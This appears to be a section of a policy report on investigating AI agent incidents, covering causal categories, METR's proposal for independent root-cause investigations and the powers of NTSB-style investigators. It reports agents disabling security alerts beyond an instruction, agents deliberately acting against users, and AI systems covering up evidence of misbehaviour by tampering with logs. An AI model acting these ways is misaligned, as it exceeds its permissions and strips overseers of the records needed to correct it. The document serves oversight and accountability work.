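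The right way to group failures depends on the decision being made. An engineer writing repairs needs to know the mechanisms, while a manager deciding whether to release the agent may care more about which mitigations are in place. In either case, the developer should choose the grouping rule before seeing the results and name the mitigation that each group depends on.

### What an investigator needs to see

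Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of AI incidents into three kinds. *System factors* are features of the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions or the software around the model, and can cause whole classes of incidents. *Contextual factors* include the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. *Cognitive errors* are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and are the closest of the three to the proximate cause.

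In one case from OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it misread the instruction as covering them. The misreading was a cognitive error. The broad instruction and the agent's ability to turn off the alerts were contextual factors. The agent's training may also have been a system factor, but nobody could tell from the incident alone.

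To test such explanations, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools, and they want investigators to have access to the system. Public incident databases usually lack useful records such as the user's prompts, the chain of thought and the browser history. Records of the surrounding software matter too. If an agent fails to fix a bug because the software showed it only some of the error messages, the transcript may make the model look incompetent.

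The agent also has to be unable to tamper with the logs. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### METR's proposal

On 28 July 2026 METR set out how independent researchers could investigate such behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outsiders leading or at least reviewing the work. In May METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

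Investigators would ask which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned repairs address the cause. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests *ablation tests*, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model changes.

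METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. Starting with the narrower inquiries seems right, because a company may need to decide within days whether to pause. Painter (2026) also stressed in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done.

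### The powers of an aviation investigator

U.S. airlines must report accidents immediately. Federal law lets NTSB investigators enter premises, examine records, test wreckage and compel witnesses to testify. The board does not need the manufacturer's consent to publish its findings, but its recommendations are not binding, and it relies on companies such as Boeing for technical help.

AI investigators have mostly had the access that developers chose to give them. OpenAI set the terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's October review of part of its risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and expect future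 reviews to have different terms. Mother Jones notes that the US government had a board that investigated major cybersecurity threats, but the Trump administration cut it in January 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to host "embedded evaluators". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and could observe training as it happens. In this respect they could see more than a crash investigator, who usually arrives after the accident. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic will pay its first evaluator, Accenture. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

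Legal powers like the NTSB's would reduce these conflicts, but investigators can only compel a company to hand over what it has kept. Regulators require aircraft to carry crash-protected recorders. If an AI developer has deleted the model saved before the suspect training stage, someone must rebuild it before investigators can rerun that stage without the suspected fault.
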